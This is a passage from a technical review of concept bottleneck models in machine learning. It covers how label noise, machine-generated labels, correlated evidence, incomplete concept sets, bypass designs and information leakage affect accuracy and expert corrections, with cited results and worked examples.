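Noise also affected the concepts unevenly. About 23% of them lost more accuracy than average, and at 40% noise the encoder got these right only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all among this 23%. A likely reason is that most concepts are absent from most species. The few that are present identify the bird, but their correct labels are also the most easily outnumbered by false "present" labels on other birds.

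Park and colleagues tried to make training more robust with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they are changed slightly in any direction. At 20% noise, this raised accuracy before any corrections from 50.3% to 54.2%. Selecting which concepts to correct by uncertainty helped much more. Ten corrections selected this way brought the ordinary model to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten random corrections, and brought the more robust model to 85.1%. At 40% noise neither method helped much, and the best combination reached only 12.4%.

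These flips are random, and random errors partly average out over many images. That probably explains why AwA2, with several hundred pictures per animal, lost only 9.4 percentage points at 30% noise, while CUB lost 51. The error in the black tern labels is consistent, so more photographs labelled the same way wouldn't remove it.

### Labels from other models

Human labels are expensive, so many newer CBMs use labels generated by other models. Knab and colleagues distinguish between choosing the concepts and detecting them in the data. A large language model often chooses the concepts by listing features that should help tell the classes apart, though some of its suggestions are irrelevant or not visible in a picture. A vision-language model, which has learned to relate images to text, then detects the concepts. The widely used CLIP converts the image and the concept phrase into two vectors,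 or lists of numbers, and computes how closely the vectors point in the same direction. Grounding DINO searches the image for the thing described and draws a box around each match. LLaVA-Phi3, a small conversational model, answers yes or no when asked whether the concept is present.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares the three labellers with human annotations on CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn coloured objects. Every labeller received the dataset's own concept list, so the comparison measures only how well each one detects concepts. The table gives mean precision, the share of reported concepts that match the annotations, then mean recall, the share of annotated concepts that the labeller found.

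| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Label quality varied so much between datasets that a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another. Grounding DINO came close to the human labels on birds but did badly on coloured shapes, which any person could label. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn shapes were too unlike the models' training images. They left out larger models because these needed too much computing power, and all three labellers they tested are now old. A current model would probably label the shapes far better, but it would still have to guess what CelebA's annotators meant by "big lips".

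If a CBM is trained on poor machine labels, correcting its concepts to their true values can also make its predictions worse. In a synthetic test by Skirzyński and colleagues, correcting every concept of a CBM trained on CLIP's labels lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

### Right labels from the wrong evidence

Even if every label is correct, an encoder can reach high concept accuracy by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. This is easy in CUB because all birds of a species share one list of concept values. An encoder that recognises the species from a bird's head can therefore predict the tail colour, the leg colour and every other concept.

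Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, worked out how accurate such guessing can be. Take a concept that the encoder ignores and *s* clues from concepts that it detects perfectly, such as "the head is black". Each clue occurs in at least a share β of the images, and when it occurs, it gives the ignored concept's value correctly with probability at least 1 − α. Some rule that uses only the clues then has an error of at most

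$$\varepsilon \le \alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

The second term of the error bound is the probability that an image contains none of the clues, assuming the clues occur independently. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.08. An encoder could therefore report tail colour with about 92% accuracy without using the tail. The theorem proves that such a rule exists, but experiments are needed to show whether training finds it.

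Margeloiu and colleagues investigated this question with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output. They computed maps for individual concepts on CUB images where the models had predicted those concepts correctly. For "wing pattern", the map covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training. For "leg color", maps computed by three different methods all missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also reports that different concepts often have similar maps, and that a model can predict a short bill without needing the bill to be visible. Margeloiu and colleagues present example images as their evidence, and they suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

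Raman and colleagues ran a more direct test by blacking out parts of the image and measuring how far each concept's predicted probability moved. If the encoder uses the tail to predict tail colour, covering the tail should change that prediction much more than covering the head. On CUB, covering the relevant part moved the prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. These nearly equal shifts suggest that the encoder doesn't rely mainly on the relevant part. Their small size is weaker evidence, since hiding the tail shouldn't change a correct "no" for "red tail".

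CUB may be an unfair place to test this, because a model can score well on its concept labels by guessing them from the species. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against concluding that CBMs can't use the right features without also testing them on datasets that label each image separately. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, does this by labeling whether an object such as a bowl is in each picture. On COCO, covering the labeled object changed the prediction by 0.144, and covering an unrelated object changed it by 0.095. The encoder relied more on the right region than it did on CUB, but unrelated objects still had about two thirds as much influence as the labeled one.

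Encoders can depend on the wrong pixels even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues drew images in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the other positions. All their encoders predicted these concepts perfectly. They then searched for changes to the pixels outside a given shape that would shift the prediction for that shape as much as possible. The prediction moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Deeper networks had larger shifts even when the number of parameters stayed the same. These are worst-case changes, so ordinary images would rarely cause shifts this large. Stronger regularisation reduced the shift to about 0.5 but also lowered accuracy, and training on disturbed images left it at 0.6 or more.

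More varied training data made concept predictions more consistent on ordinary images. Raman and colleagues compared images that shared a concept's true value and measured how far the predictions for that concept could differ. The difference shrank as the training data included more combinations of concept values, on the drawings as well as on CUB and COCO. Someone building a dataset could therefore collect rare combinations, such as knees with spurs but no narrowing.

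An encoder that relies on correlated evidence is hard for an expert to supervise. It may predict "black tail" from the bird's head, so the prediction is weak evidence that the model detected the tail. An unusual head can then cause errors in several concepts at once, and correcting the tail doesn't fix the others. Unless the label predictor was trained independently of the encoder, it has also learned to associate "black tail" with whatever the encoder's output represents, which may be closer to "looks like a crow".

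### Shortcuts and their removal

In this setting, a shortcut is a way to get the task label right with the wrong concepts. Suppose a knee counts as diseased if it has spurs or narrowing, and the encoder mistakes each finding for the other. The model still predicts every task label correctly because the rule treats both findings alike. Training on the task label alone can't reveal the swap, and concept labels provide little evidence of it if the two findings nearly always occur together.

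Suppose a patient has spurs but no narrowing. The swapped encoder outputs 1 for narrowing and 0 for spurs, and the model correctly predicts disease. The radiologist sees that there is no narrowing and sets that value to 0. Both values are now 0, so the model wrongly predicts a healthy knee, even though her correction was accurate. Correcting the spurs value too would restore the right prediction, but she has no indication that she needs to.

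Real models can also perform well on a task with poorly learned concepts. Debole and colleagues trained CBMs to predict the recorded gender of people in CelebA from 39 other attributes. A CBM trained with human concept labels scored 0.95 out of 1 on the task and 0.75 on its concepts. A label-free CBM, which learns its concepts from CLIP's similarity scores, scored 0.99 on the task but only 0.41 on its concepts. Someone who checked only the final answers would have chosen the model with the worse concepts. Leakage is part of the explanation, since concept values can carry information about the label beyond the concepts they represent.

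Some shortcuts are visible in the concept list, and an expert can delete them. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset where most training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Their main example was a post-hoc CBM, which scores text concepts with CLIP and feeds the scores to a linear label predictor. Six users read its concept list and marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the bird, such as "beach" and "forest".

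Deleting the marked concepts lowered accuracy on the worst group from 25.8% to 13.9%. Enouen and Galhotra think the model had relied so heavily on the background that it made little use of the helpful concepts among its 10 to 30. Ordinary retraining after the deletion raised that accuracy to 33.2%, but the model partly replaced the deleted concepts with others of the same kind, including "water" and "bamboo".

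Their own method, CBDebug, changes the training data as well:

1. The original model scores every training image on the deleted concepts, which shows how much "beach" or "forest" each image contains.
2. The program makes a copy of the data with the bird labels shuffled, so that background and bird are unrelated. A classifier then estimates the probability η that a given pairing of background and bird comes from the shuffled copy, and each image gets the weight η/(1 − η). A waterbird on grass might have η = 0.8 and a weight of 4, and a waterbird on a beach η = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25.
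3. The program blends pictures of the deleted concepts into some of the low-weight images and keeps their bird labels, which makes the background a less reliable clue.

Retraining on these data raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9%. The second step alone reached 55.6%, but the results varied by about 15 points between sessions, so the difference means little. On PIP-Net, a model whose concepts are typical image patches instead of words, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 79.4%. When a language model made the choices instead of users, the post-hoc CBM reached 58.3%.

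This repair makes the answers less dependent on the background, but Enouen and Galhotra didn't test whether corrections work better afterwards. In the post-hoc CBM, they retrained only the linear layer, which changed how much each remaining concept counts but not how the model detects it. An ornithologist reading the list will delete "beach" but has no reason to delete "duck-like body", even if the model detects it partly from the water around the bird.

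## What if the concepts leave out something the task needs?

The list of concepts may leave out something the task needs, even when the labels are correct and the encoder detects every concept from the right part of the image. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. An expert can see the scales but has no way to enter them into the model.

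A concept set is incomplete if it leaves out information the task needs. With a complete set, once the true concept values *C* are known, the input *X* adds almost nothing about the label *Y*. This is written *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) ≈ 0, where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another.

Suppose two concepts, *c* and *u*, are each present independently with probability ½, and the label is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The image shows both concepts, but the dataset annotates only *c*. If *c* is absent, the label is 0. If *c* is present, the label depends on *u*, so any guess is right half the time. The best prediction from *c* alone is therefore right in ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75% of cases. One bit of information about the label is missing when *c* is present and none when it is absent, so *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) is half a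 bit.

Correcting *c* cannot raise accuracy above 75%, because the expert's answer contains no information about *u*. A model that always answers 0 also reaches 75%, so knowing *c* doesn't improve on that accuracy, even though it removes 0.31 of the label's 0.81 bits of uncertainty.

### The cost on birds and animals

To measure how missing concepts affect accuracy on real images, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, kept labels for only a random quarter of CUB's concepts and a tenth of the 85 animal attributes in AwA2. With all the concepts, a plain CBM was 0.2 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network on CUB and 1.7 points less accurate on AwA2. With the reduced sets, it reached 56.5% on CUB, against 71.4% for the ordinary network, and 76.3% on AwA2, against 89.3%.

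Those CBMs were trained jointly, which probably makes the concepts look more informative than they are, since joint training lets the concept values carry some extra information. An independently trained CBM, which largely avoids this, reached just 47.6% on incomplete CUB in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier directly on the true concept values. Its results show roughly how well a model would perform if an expert corrected every concept. The classifier reached 84.9% on incomplete CUB, which kept 22 concepts, and 76.2% on incomplete AwA2, which kept nine. Their ordinary networks, which had no expert, reached 64.8% on CUB and 92.5% on AwA2.

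The two datasets have different problems. On CUB, the 22 remaining concepts still tell most species apart, and much of the loss comes from encoder mistakes that an expert can fix. These mistakes do more damage when there are fewer other concepts to outweigh them. On AwA2, even after an expert corrects all nine concepts, the model scores about 16 points below a network that gets no expert help.

Skirzyński and colleagues simulated a more natural kind of incomplete concept set than one made by hiding labels at random. Their model has to sort cartoon robots into two made-up types, and one relevant feature is whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. The feet come in ten designs, but only six occur in the training pictures, so annotators listing what they see would include only those six. At test time, 40% of the robots have one of the other four designs. For these robots, every foot concept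 is correctly marked "absent", and no concept records whether the feet are pointy.

With every concept corrected, the CBM classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, about two points below that of an ordinary network. A CBM with the concepts from the actual sorting rule reached 92.0%. The annotators in this scenario described their sample accurately, but the sample was too narrow.

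### Adding a way around the bottleneck

If the concepts leave out information the task needs, the label predictor can get it from the image through a bypass. Common bypass designs differ in where the extra information enters and what happens to it when an expert corrects a concept.

A hybrid model adds γ unlabelled units to the *k* concepts:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}_1,\dots,\hat{c}_k,\;\psi_1(x),\dots,\psi_\gamma(x)).$$

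Training pushes each predicted concept ĉ towards its label, but the ψ units can represent anything that helps with the task. An expert's correction overwrites one ĉ and leaves every ψ unchanged.

In the two-coin task, one extra unit is enough. Suppose it learns *u*, and the label predictor answers 1 when ĉ + ψ exceeds 1.5. For an image with both concepts present, the encoder might miss *c* and output 0.2, so the sum is 1.2 and the answer is wrongly 0. Once the expert sets *c* to 1, the sum is 2 and the answer is right. But ordinary training doesn't force the unit to learn *u*. It could learn the label itself, and the label predictor could then ignore *c*. The accuracy before correction might be the same, but the expert's correction would do nothing. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found in *Concept Embedding Models* that corrections to hybrid models had little effect.

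A residual connection leaves the concept part alone and adds a second prediction to its output:

$$\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) + r(h(x)).$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of numbers that an existing image network computes for the input, and *r* is usually linear. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) first trains the concept part, freezes it, and then fits *r* to correct the errors that remain. Removing *r* afterwards shows how well the concepts predict by themselves.

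Correcting a concept changes *f*(ĉ) but not *r*(*h*(*x*)). In the toy knee model from earlier, correcting the missed spur raises the score by 1.6, whatever residual is added. This fits what Laguna and colleagues found on several datasets, where a residual connection slightly improved average performance but didn't make the intervention curves significantly steeper. The residual can also count the same evidence twice. If *r* learned to add 1 to the score of knees whose spurs the encoder tends to miss, it still adds 1 after the radiologist enters the spur, and the probability of severe disease rises to 0.92 instead of 0.80.

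A concept embedding model (CEM) puts the extra information inside the concepts. For each concept, the encoder computes two vectors from the image, ĉ<sup>+</sup> for "present" and ĉ<sup>−</sup> for "absent". A scoring function turns the pair into a probability p̂ that the concept is present, and the label predictor receives the mixture

$$\hat{c} = \hat{p}\,\hat{c}^{+} + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^{-}.$$

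If p̂ is 0.1 and the expert knows that the concept is present, she sets p̂ to 1. This changes the mixture from nine tenths "absent" vector to the "present" vector alone. Her correction changes only the proportions of the mixture, so the two vectors themselves stay the same and still depend on the image.

For the two-coin task, a CEM could learn the "present" vector (1, *u*) and the "absent" vector (0, 0) for *c*. If both concepts are present but the encoder gives *c* a probability of only 0.1, the label predictor receives (0.1, 0.1). After an expert corrects *c*, it receives (1, 1). If *u* had been absent, it would have received (1, 0). The second number now gives the label exactly, so correcting *c* also recovers the information about *u*.

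CEM training also simulates corrections by replacing each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time. In those cases, feedback from the task label reaches only the vector that matches the true value, so the two vectors develop different roles.

The table shows the accuracy that each design reached before any correction on the incomplete datasets in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

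| Model | What a correction overwrites | What it leaves untouched | CUB, 25% of concepts | AwA2, 10% of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No concepts to correct | – | 71.4% | 89.3% |
| Plain CBM | The concept's value | The other concepts | 56.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid model | The concept's value | The other concepts and all unlabelled units | 72.1% | 89.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | The concept's score | The other concepts and the residual | 70.7% | 89.6% |
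| CEM | The mixing proportions | The other concepts and the contents of both vectors | 74.4% | 90.1% |

All three bypasses recovered roughly the accuracy of the ordinary network, and the CEM did slightly better. But bypasses don't always help. On CelebA, with six concepts and 256 possible labels, the hybrid model and the CEM both reached about 35% accuracy, compared with 25% for the ordinary network. The post-hoc CBM stayed below 18% with or without its residual.

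Hybrid and residual models leave the extra information unchanged when an expert corrects a concept. More recently, Marcou and colleagues tried to fix this by extending the stochastic CBM, which predicts how the concepts vary together, with 20 unlabelled units in the same covariance matrix. Correcting a concept then shifts the related unlabelled units as well as the related concepts. Before any correction, the extended model's accuracy was 68.2% on incomplete CUB, against 49.0% for the stochastic CBM, and 91.8% on incomplete AwA2, against 68.4%. With every concept corrected, it passed 90% on incomplete CUB. A linear classifier given the true concepts alone reached 84.9%, so the unlabelled units must have contributed information that the concepts lacked. Marcou and colleagues point out that the shift depends on the learned covariances, which can be too weak for a correction to change the unlabelled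 units much.

In incomplete CUB, concept labels were missing but the training photographs still showed every kind of bird. In the robot test, the training pictures also lacked four of the foot designs. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the foot shape from the CEM's vectors. A probe trained on robots with the new feet was 99% accurate, so the information had reached the vectors. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only between 30% and 90% accurate on the new ones. The label predictor had also been trained only on familiar feet, and even with all concepts corrected the CEM didn't beat the ordinary network.

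A bypass also makes the prediction harder to explain, since the named concepts are no longer its only basis. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) treat reliance on the bypass as a matter of degree and add a training penalty for it. In the two-coin task, no penalty setting could give both full accuracy and an explanation in terms of *c* alone. How well corrections still work in a model with a bypass depends largely on how the model was trained.

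### Checking a concept set in advance

A team could avoid much of this if it knew what was missing before paying for thousands of labels. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a completeness score for this kind of question:

$$\eta = \frac{a_C - a_r}{a_X - a_r}.$$

Here *a*<sub>C</sub> is the best accuracy any predictor can reach from the concepts alone, *a*<sub>X</sub> is the accuracy of the full model, and *a*<sub>r</sub> is the accuracy of random guessing. The paper estimates *a*<sub>C</sub> by training a small network on the concept scores. The score was designed to explain an existing model, but it also works for a dataset if the true label replaces the model's prediction. According to *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), a low score is a signal to label more concepts.

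For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer, the small network is unnecessary. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) proves that, with the answer *h* coded as +1 or −1,

$$a_C = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \sum_{\ell} \Pr(c=\ell)\,\big|\mathbb{E}[h \mid c=\ell]\big|.$$

In the two-coin task, the answer is always −1 when *c* is absent and averages 0 when *c* is present. The accuracy is therefore ½ + ½(½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 0.75, as before, and the completeness score is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. An empty concept set would get the same score, because always answering −1 is right 75% of the time, so a score of 0.5 doesn't show that the concepts supply half of what the task needs. When one label is much more common than the others, the accuracy of always giving that label is a better baseline than random guessing.

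The choice of *a*<sub>X</sub> can also make the score misleading. With the accuracies that Marcou and colleagues report for their linear classifier and ordinary network, the nine AwA2 concepts score 0.82, which correctly indicates a gap, but the 22 CUB concepts score 1.31, as if they were more than complete. This happens because the ordinary network is not very good at telling 200 species apart, and CUB's concept labels describe the species rather than the photograph.

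Despite these flaws, the check takes little work. It requires true concept labels for a sample of images but no trained concept encoder, so a team can run it before labelling the rest. It doesn't identify which concept is missing. To find that, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, suggest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a candidate concept would change the predicted distribution of labels. In the two-coin task, adding *u* changes nothing when *c* is absent and supplies one bit when *c* is present, so the average is half a bit, which equals the missing information.

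Their theory also explains why a gap can go unnoticed in a small pilot. They compare two linear models that minimise squared error, one using all *d* numbers of an image embedding and one using only |*C*| concept directions within it. With *n* training examples and evenly spread inputs, the expected errors satisfy

$$R_C = \left(1 - \frac{n\,(d-|C|)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right) R_X + n\left(\frac1d + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon,$$

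where ε measures the part of the ideal predictor that the concepts can't express. For an embedding of 512 numbers and 20 concepts, the weight on ε is about 0.35 with 100 examples and 0.95 with 400. With little data, a short list can beat the full embedding because the model has less to learn. As the data grow, that advantage fades and the missing part dominates the error. The formula assumes a much simpler setting than a real clinic or photo collection, so the trend is more useful than the particular numbers.

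*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) offers a check that needs no concept labels. A vision-language model scores how well each concept matches each image, and the check computes the entropy of those scores, which is low when only a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 classes, concepts written for the task had an entropy of 3.66, compared with 4.50 for terms from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The measure detects irrelevant concepts but not missing ones, so a list containing only *c* could get an excellent score.

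High accuracy after training doesn't prove that the concepts are complete either. Tapli and colleagues trained CBMs on ImageNet100 whose "concepts" were random strings such as "yeoxs", and the models still exceeded 85% accuracy. The encoder's last step and the label predictor were both linear, and two linear steps in a row are equivalent to one, so with enough strings the model could work like an ordinary linear classifier whatever the strings meant. With a nonlinear step in the encoder, replacing the relevant concepts with random ones lowered accuracy by about 25 points. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a similar control that replaces the concepts with a fixed random projection and uses a decoder to test how much of the original image information survives.

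*CBM-Bench* (2026) uses "completeness" in a different sense. It measures "output completeness" by removing a trained model's most useful concepts one at a time, then restoring them, and recording how quickly performance falls and recovers. A model does well if a few concepts support its predictions, even if the full list lacks something the task needs.

### Letting a machine write the list

Automatic discovery makes long concept lists easy to produce, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it doesn't solve the problem of incomplete concepts, because models built on such lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. The lower accuracy suggests that concepts are missing but doesn't prove it, since the concepts may be sufficient and the encoder may detect them badly.

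The accuracy gap between a CBM and a classifier without a bottleneck depends heavily on the image network. Tapli and colleagues trained CBMs with machine-written concepts to imitate a linear classifier that used the same image network. With an older network, the CBM reached 85.5% on ImageNet100 and the classifier 91.3%. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the figures were 35.4% and 47.3%. With the best combination of newer networks, the CBM reached 96.1% on ImageNet100 and the classifier 96.6%. But a CBM that learns to imitate an ordinary classifier may also learn to encode extra information in its concept values, and Tapli and colleagues say this still needs investigation.

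The robots allow a cleaner comparison because their sorting rule is known. Before any correction, a CBM with 12 concepts chosen by a language model reached 72.7% accuracy, while one with the seven concepts from the rule reached 84.5%. Correcting the machine-chosen concepts lowered the first model's accuracy, as it did for the model trained on CLIP's labels. A longer list would help only if it included the missing distinction. Automatic methods can add only concepts that someone can put into words and a vision-language model can recognise, and Espinosa Zarlenga expects both conditions to fail in specialised fields.

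## Why can a true correction mislead the model?

A correction can make the prediction worse even when the expert is right, the concept labels are right and the encoder has detected the concept. Suppose two bird species, A and B, both have red wings. For "red wings", the encoder outputs 0.95 on every photograph of A and 0.65 on every photograph of B, perhaps because B's red is duller. Both values are above 0.5, so the encoder gets the concept right every time. The label predictor predicts A when the value is above 0.8 and B when it is below, and is always correct.

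Now an expert confirms that the wings in a photograph of B are red. The value goes from 0.65 to 1, and the model predicts "A". The same happens to every other B, so if the two species are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The label predictor relied on the difference between 0.95 and 0.65, which the correction removes. Entering the 95th percentile of the encoder's outputs instead of 1 doesn't help, because that percentile is 0.95. Choosing concepts by uncertainty makes things worse, because the expert then corrects the values nearest one half, which here are B's wings.

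The extra information in the wing value is leakage, and the damage is intervention harm. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) measures this harm as the rise in expected task loss. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the harm in the example is 0.5.

Joint training encourages leakage because leakage lowers the total loss. If the encoder output 0.95 for both species, the label predictor could do no better than chance, at a task loss of about 0.69. Lowering B's value to 0.65 adds about 0.19 to the average concept loss and lets the task loss fall almost to zero. With λ = 0.01, the setting that Koh and colleagues used for birds, this change adds only 0.002 to the total loss through the concept term. With λ = 10, the same change would raise the total loss, but a smaller gap, 0.95 against 0.90, would add about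 0.27 through the concept term and still lower the total. A larger λ therefore shrinks the gap, but leakage can still reduce the total loss.

Sequential training doesn't train the encoder to produce this gap, because the encoder never receives the task labels. But the gap can still appear if B's wings really are duller, and the label predictor will then learn to use it.

### Two kinds of leakage

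Espinosa Zarlenga defines two forms of leakage with mutual information. Task leakage means that the representation of concept *i* contains more information about the task label than the concept's true value does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

In the red-wing example, the true value is always 1 and carries no information about the species, whereas the encoder's value identifies the species exactly, which is one bit. Interconcept leakage means that the representation contains extra information about a different concept *j*:

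$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

Suppose wing colour and tail length are unrelated, but the encoder's value for "red wings" is higher for long-tailed birds. The label predictor can then infer tail length from the wing value, and an expert who corrects that value removes the information about tail length.

Both forms can appear together. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained CBMs on a task where the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. With λ = 1, the values for the first concept varied with the second concept and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of those values looked more like the answer's than the concept's.

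Parisini and colleagues also describe a hypothetical clinical case in which a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which a local biopsy can't show. During training, the model may learn to store signs of spread in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes the model's hidden estimate of spread, and has no way of noticing.

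### The first demonstrations

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the concepts have nothing to do with the task. Their model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were always absent and a predictor given the true values could only guess. They trained the encoder without the task labels, then trained the label predictor on its outputs, and the model was right 69% of the time.

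The encoder's probabilities depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". The values for "is a 4" correlated strongly (−0.72) with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone is enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy.

Their second experiment left out a concept. The data came from three independent numbers, and the label was 1 if at least two of them were positive. Only the signs of the first two numbers had concept labels. When those signs agree, which happens half the time, they determine the label. Otherwise, it depends on the third number. The best possible accuracy from the true concepts is therefore 75%, but a jointly trained CBM with just two concept values exceeded 90%. Each of the two values also predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the chance that a randomly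 chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. After an unlabelled unit was added for the missing concept, the other two values still predicted the third number's sign with an AUC of almost 0.7.

These experiments showed that concept values contain extra information, but they didn't test what happens when an expert overwrites them. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, using CUB and hospital records from 17,289 patients. In the hospital task, the model used 22 concepts, such as "mild hypotension", to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which rises as vital signs become more abnormal.

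Havasi and colleagues compared soft concepts, which pass the encoder's probabilities to the label predictor, with hard concepts, which are always 0 or 1. On CUB, a soft model trained jointly with λ = 0.01 named the right species for 82.1% of the birds but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them. A hard model named the right species for 79.5% and got all the concepts right for 68.0%. The soft model was evidently identifying birds without an accurate description of them. When the researchers supplied true concept values, the accuracy of the sequentially and jointly trained soft models fell quickly, and these models still made mistakes when every value was true. The hard model and the independently trained soft model improved.

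### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is surplus accuracy, the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy any predictor could reach from the true concepts. It is 50 percentage points for the red-winged birds and 19 for the digits. A positive surplus is strong evidence of leakage, but a surplus of zero does not rule leakage out. On CUB, the true concepts identify nearly every species after the majority vote, so the surplus cannot be large however much the model leaks.

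Park avoids this problem by shuffling the concept labels between training images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels are as common as before and occur in the same combinations, but they are no longer related to the image or the answer. A model without leakage should then do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. Park's model passed this test, while a label-free CBM leaked strongly.

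Parisini and colleagues turned the two inequalities into scores. The concepts-task leakage score for concept *i* is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(Y)}\,\max\{0,\; I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)\},$$

where *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the task label. The red-wing value gets the highest possible score, 1, because it removes all uncertainty about the species and the true concept removes none. The interconcept leakage score compares two encoder values with the two true values:

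$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\{0,\; r(\hat{C}_i, \hat{C}_j) - r(C_i, C_j)\}, \qquad r(A, B) = \frac{I(A; B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}.$$

Here *r* is the mutual information of two quantities, scaled by their entropies.

Averaging over concepts, or over pairs of concepts, gives one number of each kind for the whole model. *CBM-Bench* has since adopted the concepts-task score as its leakage measure.

Leakage scores can distinguish models that look identical on ordinary tests. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on drawn 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01, and both had perfect concept and task accuracy. The first scored 0 and the second 0.674 on a measure of behaviour under intervention, where lower is better. The leakage scores correctly ranked the second model as leakier.

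Across a wider range of models on six synthetic datasets, the concepts-task score had correlations of 0.54 to 0.84 with poor behaviour under intervention. Squaring these suggests that the score accounts for 29% to 71% of the variation between models, which makes it a useful but far from perfect predictor. The interconcept score's correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.86. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, compares how well small trained classifiers predict each concept from every concept's representation with how well the true concepts predict one another. Its correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.82. The concepts-task score had a stronger correlation than this older measure on all six datasets, and the interconcept score did on three.

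A low score can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a concepts-task score of 0.052 for a plain CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and only 0.002 for an energy-based CBM. The last model scored so low because it predicts the label from the image and hardly uses its concepts. The scores can also miss information that concepts carry only in combination, because the formulas cover one or two concepts at a time. Suppose two concept values are each high or low at random, and the species depends on whether they match. Neither value alone contains any information about the species or the other value, so both scores are zero, yet the label predictor can predict the species from the pair.

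Parisini and colleagues used their scores to test what makes leakage worse. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and training often failed when λ was above about 10.

A label predictor that is too simple for the task also increased leakage, in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder makes up for it. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear label predictor can't compute this from 0s and 1s, but the encoder can adjust its values until a plain sum works:

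| Concepts present | Encoder's values | Sum | Answer (yes above 1.25) | Sum after full correction | Answer after full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.1 | No, right | 0 | No, right |
| Exactly one | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.4 | Yes, right | 1 | No, wrong |
| Both | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.1 | No, right | 2 | Yes, wrong |

Before the expert intervenes, every predicted concept value is on the correct side of 0.5 and every answer is right. If the four combinations of concept values are equally common, correcting both concepts lowers accuracy from 100% to 25%.

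### Nothing in the training forbids it

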